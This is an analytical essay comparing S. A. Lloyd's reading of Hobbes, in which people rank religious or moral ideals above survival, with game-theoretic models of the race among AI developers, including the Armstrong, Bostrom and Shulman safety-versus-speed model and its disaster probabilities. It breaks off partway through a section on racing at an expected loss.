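# Ideological and transcendent interests as sources of conflict in AI competition

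## Hobbes on civil war and the race to build AI

Companies and governments are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and many researchers who study this race explain it with game theory. In their models, each competitor wants wealth, power or safety, knows that its rivals want the same, and takes risks that it would avoid if it could trust them. Readers of the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) have often explained war in much the same way, but the Hobbes scholar S. A. Lloyd traces civil war to what she calls transcendent interests, such as salvation or duty to God, for which people will give up their lives. Some people who build or govern AI also hold strong convictions about technological progress, human extinction or the future of their civilization, and it is an open question whether models of self-interested rivals can predict what they will do.

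### What Hobbes argued

Between 1642 and 1651, supporters of King Charles I, and later of his son, fought supporters of Parliament for control of England. They quarrelled over taxes and command of the army, and just as bitterly over how the Church should worship and who should govern it. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649 and won the war. Hobbes spent most of these years in exile in Paris, where he wrote *Leviathan* (1651). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, he came to think that even the most oppressive government does less harm than a civil war, and he looked for principles on which people could build a state that would not destroy itself.

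In *Leviathan*, Hobbes asks what life would be like without any government, a condition philosophers call the state of nature. Nobody is safe there, since the weakest person can kill the strongest by trickery or with the help of allies. Hobbes names three causes of conflict: competition, which makes people attack for gain; "diffidence", his word for distrust, which makes them attack for safety; and glory, which makes them attack over slights to their reputation. Distrust can start a war even among people who would be happy with what they have. A farmer who cannot tell which of his neighbours are peaceful, and who knows that a few people enjoy conquest for its own sake, does best to subdue them all before they subdue him. Hobbes calls this condition war even on days without fighting.

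These people lack a common judge as well as a common police force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their condition as "perfectly private judgment". Each person decides what she needs, what others owe her and what piety requires. She also judges everyone else's conduct and enforces her verdicts where she can. Two people in dispute could agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling, and Hobbes recommends that they do, because no one is fit to judge his own cause. But he also writes that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", and in the state of nature nobody can make the loser comply.

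His solution is a sovereign, one person or assembly to whom everybody gives up the right of governing himself on condition that everybody else does the same. Hobbes gives the sovereign the power to make laws, decide disputes, punish offenders and command the army. He also lets it decide which doctrines people may teach, because "the actions of men proceed from their opinions". He allows no limits on these powers. If subjects could decide for themselves when the sovereign had gone too far, private judgment would return, and war might too. If some higher body decided, people would need a judge over that body as well.

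### Survival and religion in *Leviathan*

On the usual modern reading of Hobbes, people in the state of nature want above all to stay alive, and their situation is enough to make them fight, even if no one is wicked or foolish. Each person arms because the others might attack, the others arm for the same reason, and everyone ends up in more danger than if nobody had armed. A sovereign who reliably punishes attackers makes an attack do the attacker more harm than good, so people who fear death keep the peace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes two other accounts, in which people fight because they are too shortsighted to see their long-term interest, or because pride, envy and similar passions overrule their calmer judgment. Scholars still dispute which account fits Hobbes's text.

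Two of the four parts of *Leviathan*, roughly half the book, are about religion. They deal with the Christian commonwealth and what Hobbes calls the Kingdom of Darkness, and the argument in the usual reading doesn't depend on them. Religion also comes into his account of how states collapse. Hobbes argues that a church claiming the right to declare what is sin is in effect claiming to make law, which gives every subject two masters. He thinks such a church can always find a party strong enough to trouble the state, and sometimes to destroy it, because "the fear of darkness and ghosts is greater than other fears". The threat of execution may not deter a person who is more afraid of damnation.

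Hobbes also discusses people who think it "a work of merit to kill, or depose, or rebel" against their sovereign, because they expect eternal happiness in return. He answers them with an argument rather than a threat, saying that nobody has natural knowledge of life after death, still less of a reward there for breaking faith. So he worried about believers whom punishment alone would not restrain, but it is harder to tell whether he thought they were the main cause of civil war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no settled consensus on the place of religion in his theory. Some commentators think he wanted to show Christians that they could obey an absolute ruler with a clear conscience, while others think he was quietly trying to weaken their faith.

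### The AI race in December 2026

In December 2026 the leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all American or American-owned. Their competitors include Meta, Elon Musk's AI business and Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. The competition is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Governments take part too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that his administration opposes regulation partly for fear of losing ground to competitors. They doubt that China is yet racing to build superintelligence, meaning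 AI far more capable than any human, but warn that it may feel compelled to start if the talk of a race takes hold.

A cautious competitor can fall behind because safety work takes time and resources that could go into a more capable system. Rendall and colleagues point out that AGI is quicker and easier to develop for someone who ignores its safety. The least careful developer may therefore finish first. If AI helps to design better AI, even a short lead might grow into lasting dominance, and fear of that outcome could drive otherwise responsible developers to cut corners.

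Within one country, a government can sometimes stop such a race by regulating everyone at once, but the United States and China have no government above them. Hobbes saw the kings of his day in the same position and compared them to gladiators who point their weapons and fix their eyes on one another. He thought this tolerable because kings who threaten each other still protect the industry of their subjects. His reasoning is less reassuring if the weapon might escape its builder's control.

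### Payoffs and equilibrium

Game theorists describe a choice between speed and caution with payoffs, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for an actor by that actor's own standards. When the outcome is uncertain, they calculate an expected value by multiplying each possible payoff by its probability and adding the results. If an actor has a one-in-four chance of 10 and otherwise gets 2, the expected value is 4. A payoff-based model assumes that each actor seeks the highest expected value. The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor can gain by changing its own choice alone.

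Suppose two AI developers must each choose speed or caution, and neither knows what the other will do. The set-up follows Abraham and colleagues, whose players are countries, and the numbers are only illustrative. The developer that reaches AGI first gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one is cautious, its chance drops to one in four. Speed makes a catastrophe more likely, so if either developer chooses it, both incur a loss, whoever comes first.

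| Choices | Expected values if haste costs each developer 1 | Expected values if haste costs each developer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 6 each | 6 each |
| One fast, one cautious | 7 for the fast one, 3 for the cautious one | 5 for the fast one, 1 for the cautious one |
| Both fast | 5 each | 3 each |

When the harm from haste is 1, a developer does better to race whatever its rival does. Racing yields 7 rather than 6 against a cautious rival, and 5 rather than 3 against a racing one. Both developers therefore race and get 5, although each would have got 6 if both had been cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual racing is its only equilibrium. When the harm from haste is 3, caution is better against a cautious rival (6 rather than 5), but racing is still better against a racing one (3 rather than 1). There are now two equilibria, mutual caution and mutual racing, and each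 developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Abraham and colleagues' general rule is that the game is a prisoner's dilemma as long as (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, where *A* is the winner's payoff, *B* is the loser's payoff, *x* is the lone cautious player's chance of winning, and *c* is the shared cost. In the example, the product is 0.25 × 8, or 2, which lies between the two costs in the table.

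Much therefore depends on how much the actors fear catastrophe compared with how much they want to win. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, an agreement not to build becomes stable once the risk of disaster passes 10 percent, because neither side would then want to build even if the other held back. If disaster is only as bad as victory is good, the risk has to pass 50 percent. The post treats nine to one as a conservative ratio. A reader replied that victory might be at least as good as disaster is bad, since the winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe to serve its own values.

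Other analysts assume that competitors fear disaster. Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that states are rational and put survival first, and conclude that the race to superintelligence is a trust problem that cooperation can solve. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds cumulative existential risks to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. Both conclusions are reasonable if competitors value survival above all else, but they look weaker if some, like the believers who troubled Hobbes, value something else more.

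### Three claims about conviction

People who suspect a resemblance tend to conflate three claims. The mildest is that AI actors have convictions, meaning strongly held beliefs or ideals that guide what they do. One example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Rendall and colleagues discuss. He argued in 2024 that the United States must stay ahead in AI, in part because he feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. This conviction is compatible with a strong wish to survive, and Aschenbrenner wanted the lead partly so that America could give up some of it to work on safety.

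Convictions count as transcendent interests only if people rank them above survival, and it is a much bolder claim that AI actors do so. A willingness to take risks is not enough to show it. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. An official who made that choice might prefer death to defeat. But he might also expect defeat to be fatal, in which case he would still be putting survival first, or he might not believe in the danger. To tell these explanations apart, we need evidence of what officials think they are risking as well as evidence of the risks they take.

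Payoff-based models can still represent a ranking of this kind, because a payoff can stand for anything an actor cares about, including the triumph of a creed. Suppose one developer in the example believes that humanity's future depends on its winning, and so values first place at 1,000 instead of 10. The model now predicts that this developer will race even against a cautious rival unless haste carries a penalty of about 250, whereas any penalty above 2 was enough before. A treaty that relied on the old figure would fail because the estimate of the developer's values was wrong. The method itself would fail only if the developer had preferences that no set of numbers can represent, or responded to threats and payments in ways that no fixed set of payoffs can explain.

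## The view that people fight for ideals above survival

As a student, S. A. Lloyd learned the usual reading of Hobbes, in which the fear of death keeps subjects obedient. She told Marshall in *Decriminalising Hobbes*, an interview for the website 3:16, that she found it hard to accept that Hobbes had been "so stupid" as to think force was enough. In her Harvard dissertation, *Interpreting Hobbes's "Leviathan"* (1987), she argued that he was asking the harder question of how a society can stay peaceful when its members disagree about the moral and religious questions that matter most to them and will not tolerate conduct that offends their values. She developed her answer in two books, *Ideals as Interests in Hobbes's Leviathan* (1992) and *Morality in the Philosophy of Thomas Hobbes* (2009).

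One philosopher she opposed was Greg Kavka, who read Hobbes through game theory and used him to explain nuclear deterrence. Kavka liked to say that Lloyd's Hobbes was probably the historical one, but that his own was more interesting because it applied better to current events. Lloyd told Marshall that this was before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The hijackers had already accepted their own deaths, so a threat to kill them would have meant little.

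### Interests that people rank above their lives

Lloyd defines a transcendent interest as one for which a person will, if necessary, sacrifice her life and her narrow self-interest (her health, wealth and comfort). It is usually an ideal, and Lloyd calls it an interest because the person who holds it no longer distinguishes between what is good for the ideal and what is good for herself. Lloyd (1992) argues that such interests explain both why Hobbes thought societies fall apart and how he hoped to prevent this, and that half of *Leviathan* makes little sense without them.

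In a passage that Venezia, in *Lloyd’s Orthodoxy*, quotes from the 1992 book, she finds at least four kinds of interest in Hobbes:

- Narrowly prudential interests are interests in physical survival and in what Hobbes calls "commodious living", which takes some property and some liberty.
- Moral interests are interests in doing one's natural duties and meeting one's obligations.
- Religious interests are interests in doing one's duty to God.
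- The "special prudential" interest is an interest in salvation. It is prudential because the believer wants something good for herself, and special because she expects to receive it after death.

Moral interests, religious interests and the interest in salvation are transcendent only if a person ranks them above their own life. A man who prays every day but would change churches to avoid execution has a religious interest that is not transcendent. An observer may not learn this about him until he has to choose.

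Lloyd's list is open-ended. It also includes the welfare of a loved one, and in the interview she mentions soldiers who volunteer, parents who protect their children and proud people who defend their reputations. Her description therefore covers ordinary people as well as fanatics. Most people probably know someone who would die for a son or daughter, and such parents seldom threaten the state, since they generally want their children to grow up in peace. In the dissertation, Lloyd argues that such people become disruptive when the state or an opposing faction frustrates an interest they rank above their lives.

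### Why threats are not enough

Lloyd's argument starts from the claim that people act on the interests they believe they have. An atheist may be certain that nobody goes to hell, but a subject who expects to go there acts on her own belief. As Lloyd reads him, Hobbes therefore begins with the interests people say they have rather than those a philosopher thinks they ought to have.

Some subjects rank salvation or duty to God above life. They can still obey their ruler fully as long as they think God wants them to, but trouble comes when somebody persuades them that he does not. *Tempering Apocalyptic Ideals* (Jones, 2022) describes how Catholic theology could do this. Robert Bellarmine, a theologian whom Hobbes attacks by name, granted that kings have supreme authority over worldly matters. But he also held that the pope must protect souls and may depose a king who leads them astray, for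 instance by commanding heresy. A Catholic who accepted this could come to believe that the Church would damn him for obeying his king, even though the king would hang him if he refused.

A king has little to offer such a man, and the worst he can threaten is a painful death. Hobbes writes that a commonwealth cannot stand if anyone but the sovereign can give "greater rewards than life" and inflict "greater punishments than death". In another passage, which Jones quotes, he says that people who think obedience will hurt them more than disobedience "will disobey the Laws", and that civil war follows. Lloyd stresses that Hobbes does not call these people irrational, since they have chosen correctly given what they believe about eternity. A harsher penalty would not change their choice, because any earthly penalty ends. Hobbes also thought that force cannot change a belief once someone has formed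 it.

Lloyd concludes that force alone cannot secure order. Even if most people are not martyrs, a king needs an obedient army to deal with the few who are. In *Behemoth*, a dialogue about the civil war written in the 1660s, Hobbes asks what will make subjects keep the law if they are ignorant of their duty. An army might, but "what shall force the army?" He cites the London militia, which sided with Parliament, and the Turkish sultan Osman, whose own guards killed him in his palace.

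*La interpretación de Lloyd del principio de obligación política de Thomas Hobbes* (Plata Pineda, 2016) quotes Lloyd's general argument that a government cannot coerce everybody into complying, because it can use force only if a good many people already comply. Soldiers have to march, jailers have to lock the doors and taxpayers have to pay them both. The government can arrest a few hundred people who disobey out of religious conviction, but if that conviction spreads to the soldiers, there may be nobody left to make the arrests.

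This is a good argument, but it does not depend on transcendent interests. Soldiers also desert because their pay is late or because they expect the other side to win, and people who wanted only to survive could bring down a government by all running away at once. Hobbes says as much in *Behemoth* when he writes that the power of the mighty has "no foundation but in the opinion and belief of the people". Transcendent interests add a reason why the usual remedies might not work. A king can win back unpaid soldiers with money and frightened ones with a victory, but neither might win back soldiers who think he is an enemy of God.

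Lloyd still sees a use for force. The older speaker in *Behemoth* wants the king to have enough money for an army that could suppress any rebellion, so that his enemies lose "all hope of success" and cannot stop him from reforming the universities, where, in Hobbes's view, clergymen learned to preach sedition. According to Plata Pineda, Lloyd accepts that this takes both soldiers and teachers. Persuasion then secures lasting obedience by showing believers that their own religion requires it. Lloyd calls this method redescription.

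Hobbes's phrase about hope matters for predicting what such people will do. Lloyd writes that members of militant religious groups will accept death so long as they judge that their actions contribute substantially to their ends. They may still be unwilling to die for nothing, so an army can discourage them without frightening them, by making it clear that the rebellion will fail.

### The causes of the war in *Behemoth*

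If Lloyd is right, Hobbes's history should describe many people who valued something above their lives. Early in the book, the younger speaker asks how the people of England came to be so corrupted and who could have seduced them, and the older one replies with a list.

Hobbes starts with the Presbyterian ministers, who wanted to replace bishops with assemblies of clergy. He says they claimed a right from God to govern, each minister in his parish and their assembly over the whole nation. He blames them more than anyone else and holds them guilty of every death in the war. Jones explains that the Presbyterians had rejected much Catholic teaching but kept the doctrine behind this claim, that Christ's kingdom already exists on earth as the Church. In the 1640s they took a leading part in calling the Westminster Assembly, against the king's wishes, and its statement of faith identifies the Church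 as "the kingdom of the Lord Jesus Christ". Subjects who believe this will tend to fear the Church more than the king, since the Church decides who enters a kingdom that offers eternal life.

Hobbes next lists the papists, who he says were fewer, and who still believed that the pope ought to govern England although Parliament had abolished his power there. He then lists the sects that declared themselves once the troubles had begun, including Independents, Anabaptists, Quakers and the Fifth Monarchy Men. He traces these sects to the private interpretation of Scripture, by which every reader of an English Bible became a judge of what God wanted.

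The Fifth Monarchy Men fit Lloyd's description best. They took their name from a prophecy in the Book of Daniel, in which four monarchies rise and fall before a fifth lasts for ever. They believed that only King Jesus should be sovereign and that only the saints should govern under him. The king's execution horrified Hobbes, but they took it as a sign that Christ's kingdom was near. They also had political influence. Jones recounts that Major-General Thomas Harrison led them in pressing Oliver Cromwell, the commander of Parliament's army, to dissolve one parliament and set up another more to their liking. People who expect Christ to arrive soon and rule for ever have very little reason to compromise with an earthly king.

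The next group Hobbes describes is secular. It consists of the many educated gentlemen who had read Greek and Roman authors when young and had learned from them to call popular government liberty and monarchy tyranny. They came to love the ancient republics, and most of the House of Commons came from this group. Lloyd's account can include them because she counts justice and self-determination among the ideals for which people will die. But Hobbes's description establishes only that they loved a form of government, not that they ranked it above their lives.

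London and the other trading towns joined Parliament's side for a different reason. Their merchants had seen the Low Countries grow rich after revolting against the king of Spain, and thought a similar change of government would do the same for them. Hobbes is scathing about these merchants, whose only glory, he says, is "to grow excessively rich by the wisdom of buying and selling". He also thinks they miscalculated, and would never have sided with Parliament if they had understood that obedience was the way to keep their wealth.

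Lloyd concludes from this list, in a passage Venezia quotes, that "only the merchants" among the major groups that brought about the collapse acted from a non-transcendent interest, a misguided calculation of self-interest. According to Plata Pineda, she also points out that *Behemoth* does not attribute the war to the causes of conflict usually drawn from *Leviathan*, such as scarcity, competition, the desire for power and the fear of violent death.

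*Behemoth* supports this only in part. After the merchants, Hobbes's list continues with a very great many men who had wasted their fortunes, or thought them too small for their talents, and others who were strong but could find no honest work. These men longed for a war and hoped to live by picking the right side. Last, he mentions the people in general, who were so ignorant of their duty that perhaps not one in ten thousand knew what right anyone had to command him. Neither the fortune hunters nor the ignorant were serving an ideal, and the fortune hunters closely resemble the competitors of *Leviathan*. Elsewhere in the book, Hobbes says that very few of the common people cared much for either cause, and that most would have taken "any side for pay or plunder". Hobbes thinks the king lost them because he had no money.

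Lloyd could answer that these men joined a war that others had started, and that her claim is about the major groups that started it. That seems a fair defence of her account of how the war began. It seems a weaker defence of the idea that conviction kept people fighting, since by Hobbes's own reckoning a richer king could have hired many of the men who fought against him.

Her reading also has to explain why people with such different ideals fought when each could have pursued his own in peace. She attributes this partly to pride. *The Moral & Political Philosophy of Thomas Hobbes* (2010), a blog post on her work, reproduces a passage from the 1992 book in which she writes that disorder comes from diversity of opinion combined with each person's insistence that his own judgment is authoritative. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh emphasizes the disagreement itself.

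### Fear, self-defence and the maidens

*Leviathan* contains good evidence for the view that Hobbes built his theory on the fear of death. He says that some people might keep their promises because they are too proud to break them, but that such people are too rare to count on, so "the passion to be reckoned upon is fear". He adds that invisible spirits have greater power than other people, yet the fear of other people is "commonly the greater fear". If so, the threat of execution should usually influence people more than the threat of divine punishment.

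That is hard to reconcile with Hobbes's other remark, that the fear of darkness and ghosts outweighs other fears, unless he means the balance can shift. Lloyd's account of his psychology allows for such a shift. She told Marshall that for Hobbes the fear of violent death is natural, but fears acquired from upbringing, such as the fear of dishonour or damnation, routinely override it. An ordinary farmer may worry more about the magistrate than about hell until he has spent ten years listening to a gifted preacher. On this view "commonly" is accurate, but a state can still fall in the years when the usual balance of fears shifts.

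Another difficulty is Hobbes's doctrine that a promise not to defend oneself against force is always void, so that even a justly condemned criminal may resist his executioners. Many readers infer that nobody can want anything more than to stay alive. Lloyd replies, in a passage from her 2009 book quoted in *The Moral & Political Philosophy of Thomas Hobbes*, that Hobbes is explaining what we may blame people for. Human beings are animals, and they cannot be sure of mastering the impulse to defend themselves when someone is about to kill them. A moral code that condemned them for this would condemn them for being human, and reasonable people would reject it. This argument is compatible with the view that some people willingly die for their beliefs.

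Her reply explains the right to self-defence well, but it is less convincing about Hobbes's reason for that right, which is that man "by nature" chooses the danger of death in resisting over certain death in not resisting. This describes what people do, and it leaves no obvious place for a martyr who does not resist. Hobbes also says elsewhere in *Leviathan* that most men would rather risk their lives than leave an insult unavenged. He seems to have thought that people fear certain death more than almost anything, but will run a serious risk of death for quite small things. A theory of civil war mainly requires that people be willing to run risks, because rebels usually hope to survive. But Lloyd defines transcendent interests by the willingness to die, and taking a risk does not prove that someone was willing to die.

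Lloyd's favourite illustration comes from Hobbes's chapter on the intellectual virtues and their defects. In a Greek city, many young women began to hang themselves, and most people blamed the devil. One man suspected that some passion had made the women despise their lives but not their honour. On his advice, the magistrates ordered that any woman who hanged herself be left hanging naked in public, and the suicides stopped.

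Lloyd sees three layers of the mind in the story. A romantic idea overcame the girls' natural wish to live, and then their modesty overcame the romantic idea. She asks how anyone who understood this could have believed that self-preservation always wins. Hobbes, however, tells the story as an example of madness, a fit that came over some young women and then passed. It is weaker evidence about people who reach a settled view of their duty and act on it for years.

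The story also shows that another penalty can succeed where a death penalty fails. The magistrates found out what the maidens feared more than death and threatened them with it, and the threat worked without anyone reasoning with them or reinterpreting their ideas. A ruler who knew his subjects well enough might therefore deter many people who are not afraid to die. He would find it harder to deter people who fear damnation, since he controls nothing that a believer would fear more.

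### Leaders who used religion

Hobbes often writes as if the people who started the war were insincere. Near the end of *Leviathan* he asks who profited from the doctrine that the Church is Christ's kingdom, and answers that the Presbyterian clergy, like the popes before them, expected sovereign power over the people. In *Behemoth* he calls the chief leaders of the rebellion "ambitious ministers and ambitious gentlemen". The ministers envied the bishops, whom they thought less learned than themselves, and the gentlemen envied the king's councillors, whom they thought less wise. The dialogue's older speaker explains that under a Presbyterian system every minister would enjoy sharing in the government and taking revenge on people who did not admire his learning or help enrich him. The House of Commons took up the Presbyterians' cause with "pretended sanctity" to turn the people against the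 king.

Hobbes's account of why he wrote *Leviathan* is open to the same two readings. In a letter of 1662 that Jones quotes, Hobbes told the restored king, Charles II, that he wrote the book because ministers had used a "pretence to Christ's kingdom" to justify rebellion and the most horrid actions imaginable. The letter supports Lloyd's view that religion was central to the book and not an appendix to it. But Hobbes may have made his motives sound better than they were, since he was excusing a controversial work to a king whose favour he needed. The word "pretence" also suggests that the ministers were using religion cynically.

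Lloyd accepts in the interview that ambitious sect leaders instilled and manipulated mistaken ideas about religious duty to win ordinary people's support for the rebellion. She thinks this confirms her view. The leaders' ambition explains why they preached rebellion, but not why ordinary people joined it. A preacher who wants a bishop's power cannot raise an army by saying so. He has to tell his congregation that God requires them to fight, and this will move them only if they care what God requires.

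This is Lloyd's best reply to any of the objections, but it undermines her claim that the merchants were the only major group whose interest was not transcendent. If the leading ministers wanted power and revenge, their interest was not transcendent either, and she would have to revise one of the claims. Some of the ministers' followers may also have liked the sermons for reasons unrelated to salvation. Hobbes notes that the Presbyterians preached rather little against the profitable vices of tradesmen, such as lying and cheating, which was a relief to the market towns and brought the preachers considerable profit.

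Ambitious leaders with sincere followers are also difficult to bargain with. A rival could perhaps buy off such a leader with an office or a share of the government, but if he has taught his followers that compromise is a sin, he may lose them by accepting. An AI company could be in a similar position if its chief executive wants to win a market and its engineers joined to save the world, or if their motives are reversed.

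### Salvation as a longer kind of survival

The philosopher Stephen Darwall reviewed Lloyd's first book in 1994 and, as Venezia reports, thought her account was more a supplement to the usual self-interested reading of Hobbes than an alternative to it. His argument, which Plata Pineda quotes, is that Hobbes was a materialist who did not believe in a soul that could exist apart from the body. When Hobbes writes about eternal life, he means that God will raise the bodies of the faithful at Christ's second coming and that they will go on living. On this view, people who want salvation want physical survival, only for much longer.

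Hobbes's teaching about hell fits the same pattern. He held that its fires last forever but that each person who enters them eventually dies a second death. A Christian who shared these beliefs and let the king hang her would still be putting her survival first, because she would be giving up a few decades of life to gain an endless one, much as a patient accepts a dangerous operation.

Lloyd's wording partly supports this, since she calls the interest in salvation prudential. Several of the passages that best support her reading also fit Darwall's at least as well. When Hobbes warns that people will disobey if they think obedience will hurt them more, he is describing someone who compares harms to herself and picks the smaller. He describes the same kind of reasoning in his remark about rewards greater than life and punishments greater than death.

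Darwall's argument does not apply to the other interests on Lloyd's list. A person who does her duty to God because it is her duty, and would do it without hope of heaven, is not trying to survive. Neither is a soldier who dies for his country or a man who dies in a duel over his good name. How far Lloyd's reading holds therefore depends on how many of Hobbes's rebels cared about duty or honour for their own sake and how many were simply afraid of hell. Hobbes does not separate the two groups, and for his purposes he had little need to, because the king's threats fail against both.

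Anyone trying to predict what believers will do has more reason to distinguish those who obey for a reward from those who obey from duty. A believer who obeys the Church in order to live for ever may change sides as soon as someone convinces her that God will save her anyway, and Hobbes spends much of the religious half of *Leviathan* trying to convince her. A promise of safety, in this world or the next, gives someone who acts from duty alone no reason to stop. Lloyd describes transcendent interests as "non-negotiable" and argues that they violate the continuity axiom, one of the assumptions behind the numbers in a payoff-based model. Venezia thinks that such believers weigh their reasons in the same way as everyone else, but that one of those reasons always outweighs the others.

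## The view that self-interest and structure are enough

The philosophers Lloyd argued against explained conflict without assuming that people fight for their beliefs. In their models, people with modest wants end up fighting because they have no ruler and cannot trust one another. Eggers's *Hobbes and game theory revisited* traces this work to David Gauthier in 1969. Gauthier compared Hobbes's state of nature to nations that would all be better off disarming but don't dare to. He treated the state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking is the better choice whatever the neighbours do.

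That seems too bleak for Hobbes, who writes that many people would be glad "to be at ease within modest bounds". Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, point out that such people would rather have peace all round than attack a peaceful neighbour. They also criticise the models that came next. In Gregory Kavka's model, the same people meet repeatedly, so a reputation for keeping promises is worth having. But if everyone knows which meeting will be the last, nobody has a reason to cooperate at that meeting, so nobody has a reason to cooperate at the one before it, and so on back to the first. In Jean Hampton's model, the meetings go on indefinitely, so far-sighted people can keep the peace. She blamed war on short-sighted people who treat each meeting as if it were the only one. Schaefer and Sohn reply that war in Hobbes's account never depends on people being foolish.

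Michael Moehler attributed conflict to a lack of trust alone. In his model, everyone prefers peace, and each person attacks only because she isn't sure that the others do. But peace is also an equilibrium in the model, so it does not show that war is inevitable. Schaefer and Sohn add that people who want peace could simply talk to each other. In their model, people care to different degrees about having more than their neighbours, and nobody can see how much anybody else cares. Trust then breaks down until attacking is the best choice for everyone, even if no one enjoys conquest for its own sake. This strongly supports the view that war needs no fanatics, although the people in the model do want more than survival. They care how they compare with others, which is a mild form of what Hobbes called glory.

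None of this shows what Hobbes believed, and Kavka conceded that Lloyd was probably right about that. People who model the AI race can similarly grant that some developers and officials have strong convictions and still argue that the race would be dangerous without those convictions.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Much of the later work on AI races starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ* with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

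The number *μ* measures how much ability matters compared with haste. If *μ* is 0.1, the weakest team can overtake the most capable one by skimping a little on safety, but if *μ* is 10, it will seldom catch up even by dropping every precaution.

Only the winner's precautions matter after that. With probability *s* its AI works as intended, and otherwise there is a disaster that affects everyone. The payoffs are:

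- 1 for the winner if its AI works
- 1 − *e* for every other team if the winner's AI works
- 0 for every team if there is a disaster

*e* stands for enmity, which measures how bad a team considers a rival's success compared with a disaster. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins. At 0.4 it considers a rival's success 40 percent as bad as a disaster, and at 1 equally bad. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

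In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The three researchers thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organizations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. We can find *s* by comparing what one team gains and loses by lowering its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

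The team's chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. When it wins a race it would otherwise have lost, its expected payoff rises from *s*(1 − *e*) to *s*, a gain of *se*. The expected benefit of the cut is therefore *εse*/*μ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut raises its AI's probability of causing a disaster by *ε*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

If the benefit is larger than the cost, the team will cut its safety further, and if it is smaller, the team will raise it. In equilibrium the two are equal, so *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

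*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or complete safety if the right-hand side is more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*. With two teams and *μ* = 1, an enmity of 1 gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50 percent chance of disaster. An enmity of 0.5 gives a safety level of 1 and no risk at all.

### What the teams know about each other

The result is much worse if every team can see every other team's capability. Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ and the leader chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can then win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning this way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it does not try to win if *s* is no greater than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if its lead is larger than *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of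 0.4 and runs a 60 percent risk of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues average over all the leads that might occur. They also work out a case in which each team knows only its own capability, where the weaker teams take the bigger risks. For two teams and *μ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
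| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding competitors usually increases the risk. With five teams and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 60 percent if the teams have no information and 67 percent if they have full information.

The 42 percent risk of disaster is probably the best single argument for the payoff-based view. At an enmity of 0.5, each team values the other's success half as much as its own, which is about how a businessman might feel about coming second in a good market. Both would much rather see the other succeed than have a disaster, and neither is driven by a cause. The risk is still this high because the leader knows how close the runner-up is and cannot be careful without risking its lead.

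It is less clear that self-interest alone would produce an enmity as high as 0.5. The scale runs from a disaster at the bottom to one's own victory at the top. If the disaster would kill everybody, an executive who loses the race still keeps his life, his family and probably a fortune, so he might reasonably put his enmity at 0.1. At that level, with two teams and *μ* = 1, the risk is zero if nobody knows any capabilities and about 10 percent if everybody knows them all. Ten percent would still be an appalling risk, and it supports the claim that rivalry is dangerous even among people who hardly mind losing. But the larger figures in the table apply only if competitors regard defeat as almost as bad as death.

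Some competitors might feel this enmity for ordinary reasons. Bankruptcy would end a company, and a government may think that a rival with superintelligence would conquer it. Others might feel it because they think the wrong people would be shaping the future. The formulas represent enmity only as a number, *e*, so they give the same prediction whether greed, fear or a creed causes it. They show that a race can be dangerous without conviction, but not how much of the enmity in the actual race comes from conviction.

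Armstrong and colleagues think people can reduce enmity, and they sum up their advice as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." They suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging teams and agreeing on common aims.

### Racing at an expected loss

In several recent models, people who care about survival keep racing even when the danger is great. This counters the common objection that anyone who carries on at that point must have some other motive. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts more into speed. Above a certain number, the firms keep racing even though they expect to lose, on average, from the arrival of AGI.

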